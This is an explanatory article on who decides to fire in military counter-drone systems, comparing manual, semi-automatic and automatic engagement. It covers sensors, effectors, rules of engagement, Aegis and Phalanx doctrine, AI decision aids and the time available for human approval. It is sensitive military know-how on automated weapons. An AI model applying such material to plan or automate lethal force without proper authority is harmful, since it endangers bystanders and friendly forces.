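# Manual, semi-automatic and fully automatic engagement in military counter-drone systems

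## What a counter-drone engagement involves and who decides it

A counter-drone system combines the sensors, command software and weapons that armed forces use to find and stop hostile drones. Drones are aircraft with no pilot on board, ranging from quadcopters that fit in a rucksack to aircraft with the wingspan of an airliner. Counter-drone units deal mostly with the smaller kinds and leave the largest to ordinary air defence. Armies fly drones to watch enemy positions, direct artillery and drop small bombs. A one-way attack drone carries its explosive into the target and destroys itself there.

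Such drones now appear over battlefields in very large numbers. In *Protecting the Force from Uncrewed Aerial Systems*, a study for the Royal United Services Institute, Watling and Bronk (2024) counted between 1,000 and 1,300 Russian reconnaissance drones a day over Ukrainian positions in August 2023. In the fighting between the United States and Iran that began on 28 February 2026, Iran's Shahed-136 one-way attack drone accounted for 66% of the country's counterattack operations up to 9 March. That figure comes from a handbook by Joint Interagency Task Force 401, the Pentagon's lead body on drone defence, as summarised in Inside Unmanned Systems' *Small Drones, Big Problems*.

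Every force that defends itself against drones has to decide who or what may open fire. A person can choose each target and shoot, a person can approve or refuse what the software proposes, or the software can fire by itself within limits that a commander set beforehand. All three arrangements follow the same sequence of steps, which ends in an engagement. An engagement is one use of a weapon or other countermeasure against one target or a defined group of targets.

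### From detection to assessment

Military manuals divide the sequence in slightly different ways. The U.S. Army's *Counter-Unmanned Aircraft System (C-UAS)* (2023), a manual for brigades and smaller units, has soldiers detect, identify, decide and engage, and treats tracking as part of detection. (Soldier Systems Daily's *US Army Publishes ATP 3-01.81, Counter-Unmanned Aircraft System (C-UAS) Operations* announced a revised edition dated May 2025.) *Defensive Counter-Air Operations* (Schmidt and Pronk, 2021), a chapter from a NATO-accredited research centre, uses an American scheme that adds an assessment at the end. Together, the two schemes give six steps: detection, tracking, identification, decision, engagement and assessment.

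Suppose a quadcopter carrying a grenade flies towards a fuel depot. Small drones like this typically fly 100 to 500 feet up, at 20 to 45 miles per hour. A radio-frequency analyser may detect it first by picking up the signals between the drone and its pilot. Radar gives distance, direction and speed, but it has to transmit, and according to Watling and Bronk, an enemy can detect most such radars at 1.5 times the radar's own range. Microphones are cheap and emit nothing, but a single one gives only a direction. Cameras show the drone's shape and what it carries, but only at short range and in clear weather. No single sensor is enough, so command software compares their data and filters out false detections.

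Tracking means joining successive location reports into the path of a single object. The track shows where the quadcopter is heading and lets the software aim better sensors at it, which air defenders call cueing. Microphones and most radio analysers are too slow or too coarse to guide a weapon, so the software uses their bearing to point a camera with a laser rangefinder, or a fire-control radar, towards the quadcopter.

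Identification covers both what the drone is doing and whose it is. Its flight path and radio emissions suggest its task. According to Watling and Bronk, a drone that hovers and transmits steadily is probably observing, while one that transmits constantly and flies low on a fixed course is probably an attack drone whose pilot steers by video. One that flies fast and straight and transmits little or nothing is probably heading for a programmed target. Software can compare these signs, along with the drone's sound and outline, with a library of known types. Ownership is harder to determine because both sides may fly the same model. The U.S. Army distinguishes positive identification, based on characteristics of the drone itself or a coded reply from its transponder, from procedural identification, based on where, when and how high it flies. Units usually combine the two.

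In the Army's account, the decision step covers whether an engagement is needed and by what method. Software can help with both by ranking the drones in view according to threat and suggesting a weapon within range. Schmidt and Pronk place a final check that the drone has been identified correctly in this step, along with approval under the law and the rules of engagement, which are a commander's orders on when and how force may be used.

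During the engagement, a person or a machine aims and fires the weapon while other weapons keep tracking the quadcopter in case of a miss. The next step is to assess whether the attack worked, which may lead to an all-clear, a second shot or a warning to the depot. A downed drone may still carry a live grenade, so the Army calls in explosives specialists.

An error early in this sequence can affect the later steps. If the software labels a friendly quadcopter as hostile, the person deciding whether to attack sees it marked as hostile on the screen and may approve the attack while following procedure correctly.

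### What stops the drone

Whatever stops the drone is called an effector. Military writers commonly sort effectors into "soft kill", which interferes with signals or navigation, and "hard kill", which damages the aircraft. When considering who should decide whether to use an effector, it is more useful to sort them by whether the defender can undo the effect after a mistake and by what falls to the ground.

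| Effector | Can the defender undo the effect? | What comes down |
|---|---|---|
| Jammer, against the control link or satellite navigation | Largely, by switching off, unless the drone has already crashed | Sometimes the whole drone with its payload; many drones fly home instead |
| Takeover of the control link | Yes, while the drone is intact | The drone, landed where the defender chooses |
| Low-power laser that dazzles the camera | Yes, the effect ends when the beam leaves the lens | Often nothing, though a blinded drone may crash |
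| Gun | No | Wreckage, payload and the rounds or fragments that missed |
| Missile or interceptor drone | No, once it has struck | Wreckage of both aircraft |
| High-energy laser | No, once it has burned through | Wreckage; the beam can also travel far beyond the target |
| High-power microwave weapon | Usually not | Possibly several drones at once |

The American handbook ranks physical destruction as the method with the greatest risk of harm to bystanders and property. Jamming is also dangerous. The U.S. Army warns that a jammed drone may still crash and cause damage, and jamming can have effects well beyond the target. At an exercise in the United States in March 2024, Watling and Bronk watched a counter-drone system classify friendly troops' personal radios as drones and shut down a squadron's communications. That mistake could be reversed, unlike a missile hit on a helicopter, but losing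 radios in the middle of an attack puts a unit in serious danger.

A defender cannot always choose jamming, the reversible option. A drone on a programmed route needs no control link, and a drone steered through a fibre-optic cable has no radio link to jam.

### Decision-maker, executor and commander

The decision-maker is the person or machine that chooses whether to engage a particular target. The executor is the person or machine that carries out the decision by aiming and firing. A soldier with an ordinary rifle fills both roles. Most modern systems separate them, but public discussion of "automated weapons" often treats them as the same.

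The Smart Shooter rifle sight illustrates the difference. The soldier picks out a drone and pulls the trigger, but the rifle fires only when it is aimed to hit, allowing for the drone's movement. The U.S. Army manual lists its range as 120 metres. The computer controls the exact moment of the shot, which is a large part of execution. The soldier alone decides whether to shoot at the drone, and the sight will help hit a friendly drone if the soldier picks one.

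The reverse is also possible. Command software could assign targets to soldiers who fire at whatever appears on their displays, so that people do all the shooting but the software makes the decisions. A person at the trigger or a computer in the aiming mechanism is therefore only weak evidence of who decides.

The 2026 handbook makes a related distinction for American users, applying "automation" to routine work such as tracking objects and cueing sensors. It describes artificial intelligence as a tool for sorting data and flagging anomalies, and leaves people to choose what to engage. It treats "autonomy" as dependent on circumstances, with more latitude anticipated in combat than in homeland defence, according to Inside Unmanned Systems. The handbook gives guidance on how forces should use the technology and does not establish what any particular weapon can do.

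A third role belongs to the commander, who settles much of the quadcopter's fate before it takes off. Commanders issue or pass on the rules of engagement. They also determine who holds engagement authority, the power to order or permit an engagement, and they set a weapon control status. The U.S. Army uses three for drones:

- Weapons free: engage any drone that nobody has positively identified as friendly.
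- Weapons tight: engage only drones identified as hostile.
- Weapons hold: fire only in self-defence or on the order of a proper higher authority.

The practical difference is greatest for a drone of unknown ownership. A crew under weapons free may shoot it down, while a crew under weapons tight must keep trying to identify it unless self-defence applies. These advance orders matter even more when a machine makes the individual decisions, because the machine must receive them as settings for the area, kinds of target and hours.

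Commanders also choose how far down to delegate engagement authority. Lower levels respond faster but, in the Army's judgement, are more likely to destroy friendly drones. Schmidt and Welsch (2021), in *Command and Control*, argue that authority must move closer to the shooter as decision time shrinks, and that planners must set the points of delegation before the operation. American guidance signed on 8 December 2025 similarly allows commanders on the ground discretion to act against drones over military airspace, according to the Department of War's fact sheet *C-UAS Policy in the U.S. Homeland*.

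### The three modes and the "loop"

In manual mode a person selects the target and fires. The system supplies information, such as the drone's track and probable type.

In semi-automatic mode the system proposes an engagement. It carries the engagement out only after a person approves it.

In fully automatic mode, the system selects and engages targets within preset limits unless someone stops it. This mode is supervised if a person is watching who can intervene in time, and unsupervised otherwise.

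A rifle with a Smart Shooter sight operates in manual mode, despite its electronics. Other hardware can be used in any of the three modes. For example, a remote weapon station, a gun mount that a vehicle's crew operates from inside, can follow a drone by camera and keep the gun on target if it has suitable software. Watling and Bronk saw one with a heavy machine gun defeat a drone within five single shots in Ukraine in July 2024. The mode depends on what has to happen after the gun is on target and before it fires the first round, and an outside observer may be unable to tell which mode is in use.

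Soldiers, diplomats and campaigners more often describe a human as "in the loop", "on the loop" or "out of the loop", where the loop is the cycle of sensing, deciding and acting. In the usual reading, a human in the loop must approve each engagement, as in semi-automatic mode. A human on the loop watches the system and can stop it, as in supervised automatic operation. When the human is out of the loop, the system runs unsupervised. Official American policy has its own related categories.

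The phrases "in the loop" and "on the loop" are convenient but imprecise. "In the loop" fits both manual and semi-automatic mode, though searching for a target is very different work from answering a prompt. "On the loop" can describe a person watching the system whether or not they have enough time to intervene. A commander who set the limits yesterday might count as in the loop or out of it, depending on who is speaking. Speakers also often leave unclear which loop they mean. Watling and Bronk, for example, propose that software spread drone warnings through a company of soldiers "with a human on the loop". The human in that passage oversees the warnings, and the passage does not propose handing over the decision to fire.

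The word "autonomous" is similarly ambiguous. In NATO air defence, a unit in autonomous operation makes engagement decisions without its higher headquarters, and humans may make all of those decisions. Schmidt and Pronk use the word in that sense, but elsewhere in the same chapter they apply "totally autonomous operations" to machines. They wrote in 2021 that the loop concepts "have to be clearly defined" for counter-drone systems.

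### Why drones strain arrangements made for crewed aircraft

Air defence developed to deal with aircraft that are large, expensive and comparatively few. A bomber is visible on radar at long range, and headquarters can follow it on a shared air picture. Operators can infer much about its mission from its type, and a friendly bomber carries a transponder that answers a coded challenge. A senior officer at some distance from the weapon can therefore often decide whether to engage.

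Sensors detect small drones late because the drones fly low, behind hills and buildings, and reflect little radar energy. Many air-defence radars also filter out slow objects to keep the display readable, and relaxing the filter fills the screen with false returns. Birds also cause false detections, particularly with cameras that search the sky for small points of contrast. Schmidt and Welsch note that some drones appear on the shared air picture only briefly and others never do, which leaves headquarters with little or nothing to base a decision on.

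Cost and numbers make the defender's job harder. In late 2023 British forces fired Aster 15 missiles, designed to shoot down aircraft and missiles, at Houthi drones in the Red Sea. A defender can shoot down every drone and still run out of missiles, and Task & Purpose (2026), an American military news site, reports that drones have already drained interceptor stockpiles. An attacker can exploit this by sending cheap drones first. When many drones arrive together, the crew also has to make many decisions at once, though it may have planned to deal with drones one at a time. Ukraine spreads the work across about 50,000 people in mobile air-defence groups, by Watling and Bronk's account, which few other armies could match.

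Telling friendly drones from enemy ones may be the hardest part of the problem. Too many units launch drones for any central office to track, and most quadcopters lack the carrying capacity or battery power for a transponder. Russian and Ukrainian air defences have each caused a large share of their own side's losses of larger drones, and in March 2024 one of the two researchers saw Israeli troops shooting down friendly and enemy drones alike as they flew overhead. Holding fire is also dangerous. In January 2024 an attack drone approached an American base in Jordan along the route of a US drone returning there. The air defenders assumed it was friendly, and the attack killed three American soldiers.

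## How the three modes work and when each is used

If the operator does nothing, the weapon fires in fully automatic mode but not in manual or semi-automatic mode. This is the biggest difference between the modes.

### The same drone in each mode

Suppose the quadcopter with the grenade is again flying towards the fuel depot. The sensors have a steady track, and a jammer and a remote weapon station cover the approach. Displays vary between manufacturers, but the work divides in roughly the same way.

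In manual mode, the operator sees a symbol on a map with the drone's height, speed and heading, and perhaps a camera picture and a probable type. The operator judges whether the drone is hostile, checks that the rules of engagement permit an attack, chooses a jammer or a gun, and fires. The system does not fire by itself, so if the operator is busy with another track, the drone continues towards its target.

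In semi-automatic mode, the display also assesses the track and recommends a response. For example, it may identify the track as a hostile attack drone and recommend the jammer as the best response. Bullard, Ferrell and colleagues (2018) at the US Naval Postgraduate School designed the logic for a decision aid of this kind in *Counter Unmanned Aerial System Decision-Aid Logic Process (C-UAS DALP)*. The aid takes combined sensor data, identifies the drone, rates the threat and recommends a response, with an alert about collateral damage. They tested it only in simulation, with assumed sensors and weapons.

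The operator approves the proposal, rejects it or picks another response. After approval, the software aims the effector and fires it. If the operator does not answer, the software does not fire, and the proposal can go out of date. Jamming the quadcopter over an empty field may be sensible, but half a minute later the same action could drop it among the fuel tanks.

In fully automatic mode, the software compares the track with its preset limits. If the quadcopter is inside the defended area, matches a permitted type of target and gives no friendly reply, the system fires. In supervised operation, a supervisor sees the track and its classification and has to notice any mistake before the shot. The supervisor can veto that one engagement or use the emergency stop, which also halts fire against every other drone. In unsupervised operation, the preset limits are the only safeguard against a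 mistaken shot.

Changing the mode requires both permission and a working control. On American warships, the ship's command gives permission. The U.S. Navy training slide *Weapon Posture 1* allows automatic tracking and engagement "at command discretion", and operators must still take a further step before any weapon can fire. The Department of Defense directive *Autonomy in weapon systems* requires clear procedures for trained operators to activate and deactivate functions. An operator may therefore be able to switch to automatic fire without permission to do so.

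### Where the modes come from

The three modes are older than the threat from small drones. *Hands on the Trigger* (Americans for Responsible Innovation, 2026) lists the American Phalanx gun, Aegis ship system and Patriot missile system among the systems that can select and engage targets under defined conditions without a person firing each shot.

The US Navy developed Phalanx in the late 1970s as a ship's last defence against anti-ship missiles. In automatic mode, its computer identifies threats, fires and assesses whether it has destroyed the target. In manual mode, according to a US Navy training text, the operator fires after the system has identified a threat and displayed a "recommend fire" indication. By the definitions in the previous section, the Navy's manual mode is semi-automatic, because the system recommends the shot and a person approves it. Systems therefore can't be reliably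 compared by the names of their modes.

Phalanx also has limits built into its automatic mode. According to NavWeaps' *Description for Phalanx*, an entry on a naval reference site, the gun ranks the first six threats at about 10,000 yards and opens fire at 4,000. A supervisor who spots a mistake can disengage a target with what the U.S. Navy calls a manual override. A later version added a thermal imager and can engage low, slow or hovering aircraft, a description that also fits many drones.

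The American and British armed forces have used a land version, Centurion, against mortar rounds. According to Defense Industry Daily's *Phalanx CIWS*, command software warns soldiers with alarms, while a fire-control subsystem predicts the round's path, ranks the targets and cues the gun. A mortar round follows a ballistic path, so a computer can work out where it will land and ignore it if it threatens nobody. A drone such as a quadcopter is harder to predict because it can hover, turn back or change target.

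Aegis, which links a ship's radar, computers and missiles, gives a crew finer control over what the system may do automatically. Operators control it through "doctrine statements". The U.S. Navy's *Fire Control Systems*, another training text, explains that these define automatic actions for targets that meet specific conditions. A statement might cover fast, low objects approaching from one direction and leave everything else to the crew. The crew can therefore widen or narrow the range of targets the system may fire on automatically, and a ship can use more than one mode at a time.

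When people run an Aegis engagement, one person decides whether to fire and another carries out the order. *Multi-Agent Simulation of Human Behavior in Naval Air Defense* (Calfee and Rowe, 2004) describes an 11-person team on a cruiser that directs air defence for a group of ships. The tactical action officer decides on weapons release, and the missile systems supervisor fires under orders. When a doctrine statement that permits automatic fire is active, the computer does both jobs. The officer who activates the statement has made that decision in general terms, before any particular target appears.

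An older U.S. Army manual for the Patriot air-defense system lists an automatic or semiautomatic mode for engagement and, separately, an automatic or manual mode for identification. A crew can therefore approve every launch while relying on the computer to identify the target. According to *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk*, a study by the think tank CNAS, the Patriot battery that shot down a British Tornado jet in 2003 was in a mode that required human approval, and the operator accepted the computer's wrong identification.

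### Limits set in advance

Commanders delegated the decision to open fire long before computers could make it. Under the U.S. Pacific Fleet's wartime gunnery doctrine, the captain was responsible for opening fire but was to delegate the decision when time was critical. In later American practice, a captain's written orders set how much latitude the tactical action officer has. The U.S. Navy's *Battle Orders*, a training slide for officers, recommends engagement criteria and pre-planned responses for a ship that may have to move quickly from peaceful conditions to combat. An officer can interpret such orders when something unexpected happens, whereas software can only apply its settings.

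Weapon control status is the broadest of these advance orders. Its three levels (free, tight and hold) can apply to particular weapons, blocks of airspace or types of aircraft, according to the U.S. Army. A brigade could therefore set weapons free for drones and weapons hold for helicopters in the same area.

The status determines what a unit may attack, and the mode determines how much of the attack the machine handles. A soldier with a rifle can operate under weapons free, and an automatic gun can operate under weapons tight if its software fires only at tracks that meet the criteria for "hostile". Weapons free is more dangerous in automatic mode, because the machine will fire at every unidentified drone it detects, including friendly quadcopters.

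Weapons hold is difficult to combine with automatic fire because someone would have to define its exception for self-defence in advance. The U.S. Air Force's *Point Defense of Air Bases* (2025), a doctrine advisory, notes that self-defence may or may not include defending others, depending on the orders in force. The rules for a gun beside the depot might therefore allow it to fire on drones attacking the gun itself but not on drones attacking the fuel.

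Zones add a geographical limit. An American base defence zone surrounds an air base and extends only as far as the base's short-range weapons can shoot. Aircraft must follow set procedures to enter, leave and identify themselves. In the Air Force's example, higher command delegates authority to the base commander to use the base's own weapons inside the zone.

The zone also helps with identification. It keeps innocent traffic out, so an aircraft that does enter is more likely to be a threat. Aviation authorities have closed the airspace over two American submarine bases partly for this reason, and an aircraft that enters it alerts the security force.

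A no-fire zone covers directions in which a weapon may not shoot, such as toward a village or a runway. For a gun, the software has to account for both the drone's position and where rounds that miss will fall. A drone that is a permitted target can stop being one moments later if it crosses in front of a barracks.

Preset target criteria narrow the choice further. Robert Work, a former US deputy secretary of defense, explains in *Principles for the Combat Employment of Weapon Systems with Autonomous Functionalities* (2021) that American designers have restricted autonomous weapons to classes of target in an approved library and limited the area and duration of their search. He adds that such a weapon will not attack an object outside its library. This protects unfamiliar civil aircraft but also lets through enemy drones with unfamiliar shapes.

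### Command systems and two proposals to change them

Forward Area Air Defense Command and Control (FAAD C2) is a widely used American command system. Its prime contractor is Northrop Grumman, and it also sounds the alarms for the land version of Phalanx. The U.S. Air Force's qualification standard *Counter-Small Unmanned Aircraft System (C-sUAS) Operator* (2023) covers FAAD C2 and another system, Medusa.

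FAAD C2 gives units a shared picture of the air around them, but the U.S. Army notes that not every brigade and battalion has access to it. Units without it depend on a better-equipped headquarters to tell them where friendly aircraft are.

*Integrating Artificial Intelligence into C-UAS Systems to Match the Modern Warfare Advancements* (Grigoraș and Mușat, 2025) argues that even FAAD C2 leaves too much to its operators. According to the paper, operators of current systems analyse each radar track manually and activate each weapon individually. While an operator deals with one drone, others in a swarm can get through the defence. Firing also draws attention away from identification, where an error may lead the operator to shoot down a friendly aircraft.

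Their remedy is to keep people in charge of identification, with help from artificial intelligence, and to automate what follows. Once a person confirms that a drone is hostile, the system would choose the effector and manage the attack until the drone is stopped. Grigoraș and Mușat link this to "human out of the loop" operation. But under the American definition that Work sets out, a weapon is semi-autonomous if a person has selected the target. The scheme could meet that definition if the operator knows that marking a drone "hostile" will cause the system to attack it.

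Confirming that a drone is hostile is a narrower judgement than deciding to fire on it. An enemy quadcopter might be flying away, or be above a crowded road. Grigoraș and Mușat propose automating the decision step, though they list the rules of engagement and the tactical situation among the matters to weigh in it. They also describe automated interception as "completely free of human error", although people would still write the software and set its limits. They argue for their proposal but do not test it in the article.

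Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Strategic Enhancement of C-UAS through Advanced Human-Computer Collaborative Command and Control Mechanism*, put the person at a different point. Their model has four stages:

1. **Awareness:** software combines radar, visible-light, infrared, electronic and acoustic data and removes readings that do not fit. The commander monitors the search.
2. **Location:** image recognition classifies the drone, and a neural network predicts its behaviour from its path. The commander reviews the result.
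3. **Decision:** one program generates possible responses, using a method that learns from rewards which action works best in each situation. A second program, a set of decision trees that vote, rates them. The commander selects one.
4. **Action:** the system assigns and controls the effectors while the commander monitors and confirms.

For the last stage, Zhao and colleagues treat the choice of effectors as an optimisation problem:

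minimise Σ cᵢⱼ xᵢⱼ, with Σᵢ xᵢⱼ = 1 for every task j

Here cᵢⱼ is the cost of assigning task j to effector i, and xᵢⱼ is 1 if the system makes that assignment and 0 if it does not. Each task gets exactly one effector, but the formula does not limit how many tasks one effector receives, so a jammer with the lowest cost for every task could get them all. A separate model limits the flow of resources, but the paper does not explain how the two models are connected. It also does not specify whether "cost" includes danger to people on the ground, which would matter a great deal in the choice between a jammer and a gun.

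This is semi-automatic operation because the system acts on a plan the commander has selected. However, the paper's introduction describes "the system taking over decision-making duties from the users".

Zhao and colleagues tested the model in three field exercises: a surprise attack at close range, a swarm of 12 drones from three directions, and a mixed attack by drones that relied on inertial navigation. The system stopped all 17 drones. In a timeline that matches the mixed attack, the commander had only seconds for each decision. Identification and its review took five seconds, from second 22 to second 27, and choosing a response took another four. The equipment then worked for 58 seconds under the commander's supervision. Later the commander intervened by hand and made a second decision, which took eight seconds.

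The exercises show that the equipment could work together while a commander made the choices, but not that sharing the work improved the result, because no crew faced the same attacks with a manual system. Zhao and colleagues report no friendly or civil aircraft that the system had to avoid engaging, so the perfect score gives no information about wrongful engagements. Some of the figures conflict, such as the distance of the first detection in the close-range exercise, which is 1.85 kilometres in the text and 2.85 in a table.

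### Matching the mode to the situation

The matches below are inferences from these designs and doctrines, and a commander could reasonably depart from them.

| Situation | Suggested mode | Main reason | Where sources disagree |
|---|---|---|---|
| One unidentified drone in peacetime | Manual | There is often time to look for the pilot, and the drone may be harmless | How far a commander should coordinate before acting |
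| Base near civil air traffic | Semi-automatic, under weapons tight | The crew needs fast proposals but must exclude civil aircraft | Whether the person should control identification, the response or both |
| Ship or convoy under attack | Supervised automatic for a ship facing missiles; semi-automatic for most convoys | Missiles leave little time; a convoy moves among other people | Whether to rely on automatic fire in an uncertain situation |
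| Mass attack at night | Supervised automatic, in airspace cleared of friendly aircraft | Individual approvals could overwhelm the crew | Whether a person can approve drones in groups instead |
| Jamming as against gunfire | More automation for the jammer than for the gun | The crew can usually switch off a jammer | Whether jamming is harmless enough |

The best response to a lone drone in peacetime may be to go after its pilot rather than use an effector. In an interview with CTC Sentinel (2026), an official from the American counter-drone task force recommended trying this first and called counter-drone equipment "the last resort". The official described a recent case at a military installation in which the team located the ground control station. Going after the pilot works less well when the drone flies a programmed route, because the operator may be far away.

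American sources differ on how quickly a commander in the United States should act. The Department of War's new homeland guidance emphasises the local commander's discretion. The Air Force advisory, which is several months older, stresses coordination with civil agencies but warns that this can delay the response if nobody has planned for it.

Near civil air traffic, a manual system may be too slow and an automatic one too indiscriminate. In semi-automatic mode, software finds the drone among many tracks and a person checks that the target isn't an airliner or an ambulance helicopter. Grigoraș and Mușat would concentrate human effort on that check, while Zhao and colleagues also have the commander choose the response. Both the identification and the response matter here, because gunfire or jamming used against a correctly identified drone could still endanger nearby aircraft.

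The disagreement is sharper at sea. *Trust in the Machine* (Montgomery, 2019) opens with a fictional American destroyer in the South China Sea. The crew has configured Aegis to require an operator's permission, and a key-operated switch disables the missile launcher. Supersonic missiles hit the ship before the crew can respond effectively. Montgomery, a US Navy commander, uses the story to argue that peacetime settings may require more time than a crew has. Calfee and Rowe accept that missiles can be too fast for human teams, but they consider it dangerous to fully automate air defence because conditions vary so widely.

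Montgomery's argument is strongest for the missiles in the story, which travel at three times the speed of sound. A ship facing only slow drones may be able to require a person's approval before firing and reserve automatic fire for faster threats, as Aegis doctrine statements allow. A convoy has a further reason for caution because its defended zone moves with it, so a safe direction of fire on one stretch of road may point at houses on the next.

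Designers created automatic modes to counter mass attacks. Work describes the automatic modes of Aegis and Patriot as a way to cope with raids that would overwhelm human operators. Both systems can return quickly to human control, which he considers especially important when friendly aircraft are in the defended airspace. Darkness makes it harder for a supervisor to confirm a target by eye, so commanders have more reason to keep their own drones out of the area before they permit automatic fire.

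Group approval may offer a middle course. In the swarm exercise by Zhao and colleagues, the commander chose a response for each of three directions and revised one plan during the attack. The system stopped all 12 drones in 131 seconds. The method depends on every object in a group being hostile, because the approval would also cover a friendly drone returning home among the attackers.

A crew can also set the mode separately for each effector. Against the quadcopter at the depot, the jammer might start automatically while the gun fires only after approval. Grigoraș and Mușat support this kind of distinction, suggesting that full autonomy may be workable where using an effector carries minimal risk.

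Some designs do not separate automatic jamming from automatic firing. The U.S. Navy's *Phalanx Close-in Weapon System (CIWS)*, a training text that also covers a ship self-defence system, describes one automatic mode that can fire weapons, jam, release decoys or combine them. Jamming can also carry more than minimal risk. In one exercise, a counter-drone system shut down a squadron's radios. An automatic jammer therefore needs its own limits, including which frequencies it must not jam and how long it may transmit.

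## How much time a person has to approve, veto or stop

A person can approve or veto a shot only from when a sensor detects the drone until the last moment the defence can fire and still stop it at a safe distance. Classifying the track takes up part of that time, and the longer the effector's flight, the earlier the defence has to fire.

### The time budget

Suppose a drone flies straight at the defended site and an interceptor takes off from the site to meet it. The time left for human decisions is then:

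decision time = (D − S)/v − C − S/u

D is the distance at which sensors detect the drone, and S is the distance at which the defence must stop it. The drone's speed is v, the interceptor's speed is u, and classification takes time C.

Suppose a drone flies at 50 metres per second (m/s), or about 110 miles per hour. This is within the 70 to 140 miles per hour that the American handbook gives for medium drones such as the Shahed-136, according to Inside Unmanned Systems. Sensors detect the drone 5 km away, and an interceptor flying at 80 m/s must stop it 1 km away. The drone covers the 4 km between those points in 80 seconds. Classification takes 15 seconds and the interceptor's flight takes 12.5, which leaves about 52 seconds for decisions.

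A quadcopter flies more slowly, but sensors usually detect it much later. The other rows of the table assume a small drone flying at 20 m/s, the top of the handbook's speed range for that class. They also assume that sensors detect the drone at 600 metres and that the defence must stop it 200 metres out.

| Illustrative case | Seconds until the drone reaches the stopping distance | Classification | Effector flight | Left for decisions | Approvals at 10 seconds each |
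|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 m/s, seen at 5 km, interceptor | 80 | 15 | 12.5 | 52.5 | 5 |
| 20 m/s, seen at 600 m, interceptor | 20 | 15 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 0 |
| The same small drone, jammer | 20 | 15 | About 0 | 5 | 0 |
| The same small drone, interceptor, faster classification | 20 | 5 | 2.5 | 12.5 | 1 |

A quicker effector gains only 2.5 seconds against the small drone, while quicker classification gains ten. Five seconds is realistic for some equipment, since identification and the commander's review took that long in one of the field exercises by Zhao and colleagues. Another 200 metres of detection range would also add ten seconds.

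Missile-defence analysts also budget time for decisions. *Space-based Missile Defense* (2026) calculates its results twice, once with no decision time and once with 30 seconds. The 30 seconds delay the interceptor's launch from 45 to 75 seconds after the enemy missile takes off. By then a solid-fuel missile has travelled about 70 km and is 40% of the way through its burn, which leaves fewer places to intercept it.

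Patriot crews defending Al Udeid air base against Iranian missiles expected to have about two minutes to respond, according to General Caine, quoted in TWZ's *Largest Patriot Salvo in U.S. Military History Launched*. A crew facing a quadcopter can have less time, even though a quadcopter is far slower than a missile.

### Several drones at once

In the 5 km example, one operator who needs ten seconds per approval can approve engagements against five drones that arrive together. This assumes that the software classifies all the drones at once, that an interceptor is ready for each and that the operator never pauses or goes back to a track.

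The defence weakens gradually after the fifth drone. The operator approves the sixth 7.5 seconds too late, and the interceptor meets it about 770 metres out instead of 1 km. The seventh gets to within about 460 metres and the eighth to about 150. The ninth reaches the site before the operator has dealt with it.

The time between drones matters as much as the total number. The same operator could keep up with one drone every ten seconds until the interceptors run out or the operator loses concentration. An attacker who wants to saturate the defence therefore has a reason to make the drones arrive together.

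The defender can respond by speeding up approvals, detecting drones earlier or adding operators. Cutting each approval to five seconds would double the number of drones one operator can handle from five to ten, while another kilometre of detection range would raise it to seven. Without either change, a defence against 50 simultaneous drones would need ten operators, provided no two ever worked on the same track.

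Research on people who control groups of robots finds a similar limit. According to *UAV-SwarmAgent* (2026), the number of robots one operator can handle depends on how long each robot can go without attention relative to how long the operator must spend on it. *GURU* (2026) reports that in field studies for DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, one person supervised 100 air and ground robots, but the measured workload repeatedly crossed the overload threshold. Those robots were friendly and could continue their tasks unattended, whereas an attack drone reaches its target if the operator neglects it.

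When the defence can't engage every drone in time, the order in which it engages them matters. *Reinforcement Learning for Decision-Level Interception Prioritization in Drone Swarm Defense* (Palmas, 2025) tested whether software could learn to choose a better order than a programmer's fixed rule would. In the simulation, 50 attack drones flew at three zones of different value, defended by four effectors. Each effector had to turn towards its target and recharge for half a second after firing. The sensors gave imprecise positions and often gave the wrong size for a drone's explosive charge.

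The fixed rule gave priority to drones with large charges that were near large or valuable zones. The learned policy was trained over 80 million simulated steps, with a penalty whenever a drone hit a zone. Palmas then ran 500 simulated attacks. Average damage was 40.7% of the possible maximum with the learned policy and 52.1% with the fixed rule. The learned policy also kept the effectors locked on a target 67% of the time, compared with 53% for the fixed rule.

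The gain is large for a change in software alone, but the test favoured software that learns from practice. The attackers followed paths computed in advance and did not react to the defence. The test also had no decoys, which Palmas left for future work. Every drone was hostile, so the program never had to avoid targeting a friendly one. The test compared the program with only one hand-written rule, and a better rule might have narrowed the gap.

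Palmas presents the program as an aid to a human operator who approves or changes its recommendations, but no human took part in the tests. The simulated drones started about 157 to 200 metres from the centre of the most valuable zone, and the fastest flew at 30 m/s. On a direct path, the fastest drones would arrive in about five to seven seconds, before an operator could complete even one ten-second approval. The result is therefore better evidence that the program can rank targets in automatic mode than that it can help a person approve them one by one.

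A ranked list of attackers can also change faster than a person can read it. *Critical Infrastructure Defense Against Aerial Swarms Under Sensing Uncertainty* (Pandey and Muniraj, 2026) describes a method that ranks attackers by how soon they will enter the protected zone and how uncertain the sensor data are. The method limits how often the software reassigns a defender, because constant switching makes the defence unstable. A similar limit on how often the displayed list changes would probably help an operator.

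### How sure the defence must be before it fires

More time usually brings better evidence, but the defence may have to act before the evidence is good. The choice depends on what each kind of mistake would cost. Let p be the probability that a track is hostile, L_wrong the loss from a wrongful engagement and L_miss the loss from letting an attacker through. The expected loss from firing is (1 − p) × L_wrong, and the expected loss from holding fire is p × L_miss. Firing has the lower expected loss only if:

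p > L_wrong/(L_wrong + L_miss)

The rule belongs to a branch of machine learning that deals with errors of unequal cost, the subject of *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*.

Suppose an attack drone reaching a fuel depot counts as a loss of 20 units. If the only other aircraft nearby are friendly quadcopters, each counted as one unit, the threshold for firing is 1/21, so the defence should fire at anything more than about 5% likely to be hostile. If the track might be a helicopter with a crew, counted as 100 units, the threshold rises to 83%.

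A commander can't value the lives of a helicopter crew as precisely as the formula does, and the law limits which losses a commander may trade against each other. The formula still helps to explain why one setting can't suit every effector. Jamming can often start on weaker evidence than gunfire, because a mistake with a jammer usually does less harm.

The formula compares firing now with never firing. While there is still time to decide, the operator can also wait for a clearer camera picture, which may be better than either. The operator loses that option as the drone approaches the last useful firing point.

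The probability p also depends on the base rate, which is the share of tracks in the area that are hostile. A hypothetical classifier detects 99% of hostile drones and raises a false alarm on 1% of harmless tracks. If one track in 1,000 is hostile, 100,000 tracks include 100 hostile ones. The classifier flags 99 of those and 999 of the 99,900 harmless tracks, so only 99 of its 1,098 alarms, or about 9%, are correct.

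If half the tracks are hostile, 99% of the alarms are correct. A crew could therefore find that the same classifier's alarms are almost all correct during a mass attack but mostly wrong at a quiet base near an airport.

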